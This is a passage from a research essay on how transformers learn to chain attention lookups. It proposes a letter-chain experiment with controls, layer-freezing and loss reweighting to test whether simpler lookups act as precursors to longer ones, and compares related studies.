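In a single layer, the attention that the final question mark pays to a bit depends only on that bit and its position. It can't depend on what came just before the bit. Each head therefore produces the same summary of the bits wherever the first question mark is. But moving that question mark can make any of the bits the right answer, so the summaries have to contain all of them. With $h$ heads, vectors of length $m$ and numbers stored to $p$ bits of precision, the summaries hold roughly $hmp$ bits. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, this gives

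$$hmp \ge c\,n$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. A one-layer network therefore has to grow in proportion to the prompt. In a two-layer network, $h$ and $m$ can stay fixed, and $p$ has to grow only as $\log n$.

For short prompts, the proof rules out very little. A one-layer network with eight heads, vectors of 128 numbers and 16-bit precision has an $hmp$ of 16,384, while a 101-token prompt of this kind contains only 50 bits. A small experiment should therefore include a one-layer network and check that it fails. The proof also applies only when each key comes from a single token. One layer can be enough if the keys blend neighbouring tokens, as in Olsson and colleagues' experiment, or if an item and its label share a token, as in Nguyen and Reddy's.

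Longer patterns don't necessarily need more layers. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can represent the counting strategy for Markov chains in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, whatever that number is. Counting triples therefore needs no more layers than counting pairs, although a long chain of lookups does need more than a short one.

Sanford and his co-authors proved in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) that a transformer with one head per layer can perform such a chain of $k$ lookups with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, where the brackets mean rounding down.

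| Lookups in a row | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers that are enough | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The first two layers perform one lookup at every position, as in an induction head. Each additional layer can join two chains of lookups into one twice as long, as in the multi-step questions that Wang and colleagues studied.

If a well-known conjecture about parallel computing is true, networks can't do much better than this without becoming much wider. When Sanford and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of chains with up to 16 lookups, the networks also followed the pattern closely. Four layers handled chains of up to four lookups, five layers up to eight, and six layers up to 16.

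Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, suggests that such requirements could explain why some abilities appear only in larger models. This explanation is unlikely for short chains because six layers are enough for 16 lookups and GPT-3 has 96 layers, although a language model also needs its layers for other things.

### A task with three levels

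An experiment could use one, two and four lookups. A short prompt with two chains might list these letters:

c p k b d k r c f d g r m g a f

Each pair of letters is a link, so "a f" leads from a to f. The prompt ends with a question that gives a number of lookups and a starting letter.

| Question | Path | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a | a → f | f |
| 2 a | a → f → d | d |
| 4 a | a → f → d → k → b | b |

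The links of each chain appear in reverse order because attention can only use earlier tokens, so each link has to come after the one it leads to. The second chain, from m to p, makes it harder to find the answer from its position alone. With eight chains, a network that used only the usual positions of the fourth links would be right one time in eight. Choosing new random links for every prompt prevents the network from storing them in its weights.

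Four layers should be enough for all three levels, and six would leave a margin. Two-layer networks would be a useful check, because they should learn only single lookups. If they also answer the four-lookup questions, the task has a shortcut.

The network should see all three kinds of question from the start, in random order and equal numbers. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) instead describes training a model on longer chains of facts only after it reaches 95% accuracy on shorter ones. That may train a model well, but it fixes the order of learning in advance, so it can't test the claim about order.

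Comparisons also have to match the number of examples at each level. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) reports that models learned one version of a lookup task abruptly after about 700,000 examples, while models trained on eight versions together learned none of them in the same number of steps. The mixed models had seen only 128,000 examples of each version, so their failure doesn't show that mixing tasks prevents learning.

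### Blocking the simpler operation

Blocking single lookups during training should delay longer chains, but this is a weak test because every longer chain includes single lookups. A network that can't match tokens at all will fail at longer chains even if learning single lookups never helps it learn them. A better test would replace the one-lookup questions with an unrelated task and keep the other questions unchanged. The network could still learn a single lookup as part of a longer chain, but it would no longer be trained on single lookups alone.

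The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that disabling attention heads in a finished model doesn't show what caused an ability to develop, so researchers would have to disable them during training.

The unrelated task matters because Kim and colleagues found that many combinations of tasks shorten one another's plateaus. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* gives another reason for caution. Adding the rules one at a time helped its networks, but they also succeeded when they learned both rules together without masking and saw the masked inputs later. An easier start therefore helped even when it didn't teach one rule before the other.

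Two control tasks would be better than one. The first could be to output the letter at a given position, such as the seventh, which requires copying a letter to the output but not matching one letter with another. The second could be to classify whether the prompt contains an odd or even number of some symbol, which requires neither. If training on the first task helped as much as training on single lookups, the benefit would probably come from learning to output letters. That would be the same kind of dependence that Reddy found between the classifier and attention, not a dependence between two lookup skills.

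### Supplying it in advance

A network that can already perform single lookups should learn longer chains sooner. Researchers could test this by training one network on single lookups and others on each control task for the same length of time, then comparing how quickly they learn longer chains. They should also report the total training time, because if single lookups take longer to learn than they save later, learning them first doesn't speed up training overall.

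Researchers could also supply the lookup directly by clamping part of the network. Singh and colleagues found that supplying an attention pattern alone made little difference, so the clamp has to put the lookup's result where later layers can read it.

If the network reuses the simpler operation, its longer chains should depend on the same weights. Disabling one head at a time is a poor test. In the network studied by Singh and colleagues, disabling the strongest induction head reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point, because weaker heads made up for it. Researchers could instead freeze the layers that perform single lookups and see whether the remaining layers can learn longer chains. Letting those layers change slightly would be fairer, since reuse may require small adjustments.

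### Varying the strength of the precursor

Evidence that an ability depends on a precursor is more convincing if a stronger precursor has a larger effect. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes a way to vary the precursor's strength. Wang and Murfet trained a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters and identified the tokens most closely associated with its induction heads. They then retrained the model with the loss on those tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four random seeds for each multiplier.

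With a weight of 0, induction heads almost never formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed sooner and matched more strongly. Ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a weight of 4 often had three. In the three-level task, researchers could change the weight on one-lookup questions in the same way. They should then measure how well each network performs lookups, because doubling the weight won't necessarily double the strength of the skill.

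Wang and Murfet also found that the heads attending to the previous token changed in much the same way as the induction heads. Changing the loss may therefore alter several possible precursors at once, and separating them would require clamping.

### Measuring waits and new combinations

The jump claim requires the wait between one level and the next to shrink. Three levels give only three waits, including the first, so it would be worth adding chains of eight lookups, which five layers can handle. Researchers should measure the loss as well as the share of correct answers. They should also compare each score with what single lookups predict. If each lookup is independently right 80% of the time, four in a row will all be right only 41% of the time. A score that only matches that prediction wouldn't show that the network had learned chaining suddenly.

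Testing the zero-shot claim requires another version of the task, in which every letter has a red link and a blue link. The question would list the colours to follow, such as "red blue blue red", with no worked examples. Researchers would leave some colour sequences out of training and then test the network on them. The network might need more layers for this version, because the correct link depends on the question.

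Success on the new orders would show that the network could combine familiar steps by following an instruction. Such success isn't guaranteed. The models in *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* scored 3% or less on settings of the lookup task that were absent from training, below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

### How many runs are enough

Musat and colleagues found that when several circuits can solve a task, the starting weights can determine which one forms. In their simplified networks, a small change in those weights could lead to a different circuit. Their analysis also covers chained lookups and gives a small set of measurements for tracking each circuit's growth, which would be useful in this experiment.

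With only a few runs, researchers can easily mistake luck for an effect. Suppose they train six ordinary networks and six with single lookups blocked, and three of the blocked networks fail while all the others succeed. If blocking had no effect, all three failures would fall in the blocked group about 9% of the time. With 20 networks in each group and ten failures, all ten would fall in the blocked group by chance only about 0.02% of the time.

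### What the rival explanations predict

The cascade hypothesis has three main alternatives. The tasks might share some general structure that almost any related training teaches. The skills might be independent and appear in an order that depends on how common and difficult they are. Or the apparent jump might come from scoring a chain as correct only when every lookup is right.

| Test | Cascade | Generic shared structure | Independent skills | Scoring artefact |
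|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace single lookups with a control task | Longer chains come later or never | Little change | No change | Later, as accuracy per lookup predicts |
| Start with single lookups | Longer chains come sooner | Sooner | No change | Sooner, as accuracy per lookup predicts |
| Start with a control task | Little change | Sooner | No change | Little change |
| Freeze the lookup layers | Later layers build on them | Depends on what the tasks share | Later layers need a separate solution | No clear prediction |
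| Strengthen single lookups | Larger effect on longer chains | Little extra effect | No change | Follows accuracy per lookup |
| Measure the waits | They shrink | No fixed pattern | They follow frequency and difficulty | No jump in the loss |
| Ask for new combinations | Success without examples | No clear prediction | Failure | Accuracy falls with length |
| Compare many runs | Failure at one level carries over to the next | Failures tend to occur together | Failures are scattered | Gradual differences between runs |

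A cascade and generic shared structure both predict that starting with single lookups will help, so the best way to tell them apart is to compare the second and third rows. Replacing the one-lookup questions keeps the competition for updates roughly equal. If researchers only removed them, the network might learn the longer chains sooner because fewer tasks were competing.

The explanations can also each be partly true. A network might reuse single lookups while the scoring makes its improvement look more sudden than it is. The dependence claim would then hold, but the jump claim would need the evidence from the loss and the waits.

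### The closest existing experiments

Muşat has already run part of this experiment. His networks received four interleaved chains and had to follow each one to its end. In one version, they had to give every item along the chain, and in the other only the last item. He trained 64 networks on each version, with one to eight layers.

None of the networks learned to give the last item alone, even for chains of three lookups. When they had to give the intermediate items too, sufficiently deep networks learned chains of five, and always learned the earlier items first. This is strong evidence that rewarding simpler lookups makes longer chains easier to learn. But the networks trained on intermediate items also received more information about each prompt, and no control network received equally detailed feedback on an unrelated task. The networks also trained for only 10,000 steps, so those that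 failed might have succeeded with more training.

Muşat examined how the skills developed in a 24-layer network as it learned chains of four lookups. After a long period of slow progress, an induction head appeared abruptly. Soon afterwards, another head reused it to perform the second lookup. Two more heads then extended the chain to three and four lookups, but the last appeared much later than the third. So the network built longer chains from shorter ones, as a cascade requires, but the intervals between new heads didn't keep shrinking. He tracked this timing in only one network.

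*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026) tested training existing language models on easier problems before harder ones. Each problem gave a set of rules and a conclusion to prove, and the model had to choose the next step without writing out its reasoning. The measure of difficulty was the lookahead, the number of steps the model had to search ahead to choose correctly. Training began with short searches and added longer ones once the model reached 98% accuracy.

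When training started with easier problems, Qwen3-0.6B reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads up to 256, compared with about 45% when it trained on the full range from the start with the same amount of computation. When the maximum lookahead was between 96 and 128, both methods worked, but starting with easier problems took about 80% as much computation at 96 and 44% as much at 128. The maximum also had to rise in small enough steps, since training stalled at 128 when the steps were 64.

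Progress slowed as the problems got harder. Pythia-1.4B completed 75 levels, each raising the lookahead by one, and the last five took about 42% of all the computation. So easier problems helped with harder ones, but learning didn't speed up as a jump would require. The experiment didn't include an unrelated task for comparison, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the particular skills in the easier problems.

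| Study | Requirements met, fully or partly | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy | Removes the benefit of an early strategy | Only one complete operation, few runs |
| Singh and colleagues | Supply parts of an induction head | No harder operation |
| Kim and colleagues | Start from other tasks, including retrieval | No harder task that clearly needs retrieval |
| Wang and colleagues | Remove shorter questions, and longer ones fail | Some links are in the weights, no unrelated task |
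| Lee and colleagues | New combinations without composite examples | Subtask examples in the prompt, two seeds |
| Gibson and colleagues | Change the speed of competing strategies, many runs | Test competition, not a chain of skills |
| Şahin and colleagues | Suppress copying during training, random-masking control | Some matching remains, few runs |
| Muşat | Several levels, stable order, signs of reuse | No unrelated task, waits don't shrink steadily |
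| Huang and colleagues | Train on easier problems first | No unrelated task, waits grow |
| Wang and Murfet | Vary the strength of induction heads | No test of a harder skill |

### From a small network to a language model

Even a clear result on letters wouldn't show that language models learn the same way, since ordinary text offers many other ways to learn the same skills. Huang and colleagues found that pretraining helps with their task. Pythia-1.4B reached a lookahead of 23 with about 53 times less computation than the same network started from random weights. Checkpoints with more pretraining also needed less computation. But pretraining teaches a model many things, so these comparisons don't identify which skill helped.

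Şahin and colleagues have released their checkpoints, so researchers could narrow this down with relatively little computation. They could train the ordinary and Hapax models on Huang and colleagues' problems and compare how much computation each needs. If the Hapax model needed much more, copying would be a more plausible precursor. If it needed about the same amount, strong copying probably wouldn't matter for this skill. The extra training would itself reward lookups, though, so the experiment would show only whether copying gives a model a head start.

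A fuller test would train open models from scratch and change how much they learn from single lookups in ordinary text. Muşat takes an example of a harder lookup from a Wikipedia article about llamas. The article says that llamas live in herds and that a cria is a baby llama, then describes the females of the herd gathering around a newborn cria. To predict "herd" from the earlier text, a model has to connect crias with llamas and llamas with herds. Researchers could reduce the loss weight of tokens that a single lookup can predict, keep the weight of examples like this one unchanged, and measure when the model learns these harder lookups.

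Each remaining token should keep its usual weight, so that the model doesn't get the extra practice at harder predictions that the Hapax model got. A control model should lose the same number of tokens at random throughout training, not just for the first 5,000 steps. Şahin and colleagues saved checkpoints every 100 steps, or about 0.2 billion tokens, which would be frequent enough to see whether the gaps between skills shrink.

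The models could be tested without worked examples, using questions like those Muşat used on finished models. One prompt might be "Alice lives in Switzerland. Bob lives with Alice. Charlie lives with Bob. Where does Charlie live?" If models with weaker single lookups learned to answer later than the random controls, and the delay grew with the length of the chain, part of the cascade would hold in language models. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes, with several runs at each, would show whether the same delay could make an ability seem to appear suddenly with scale.
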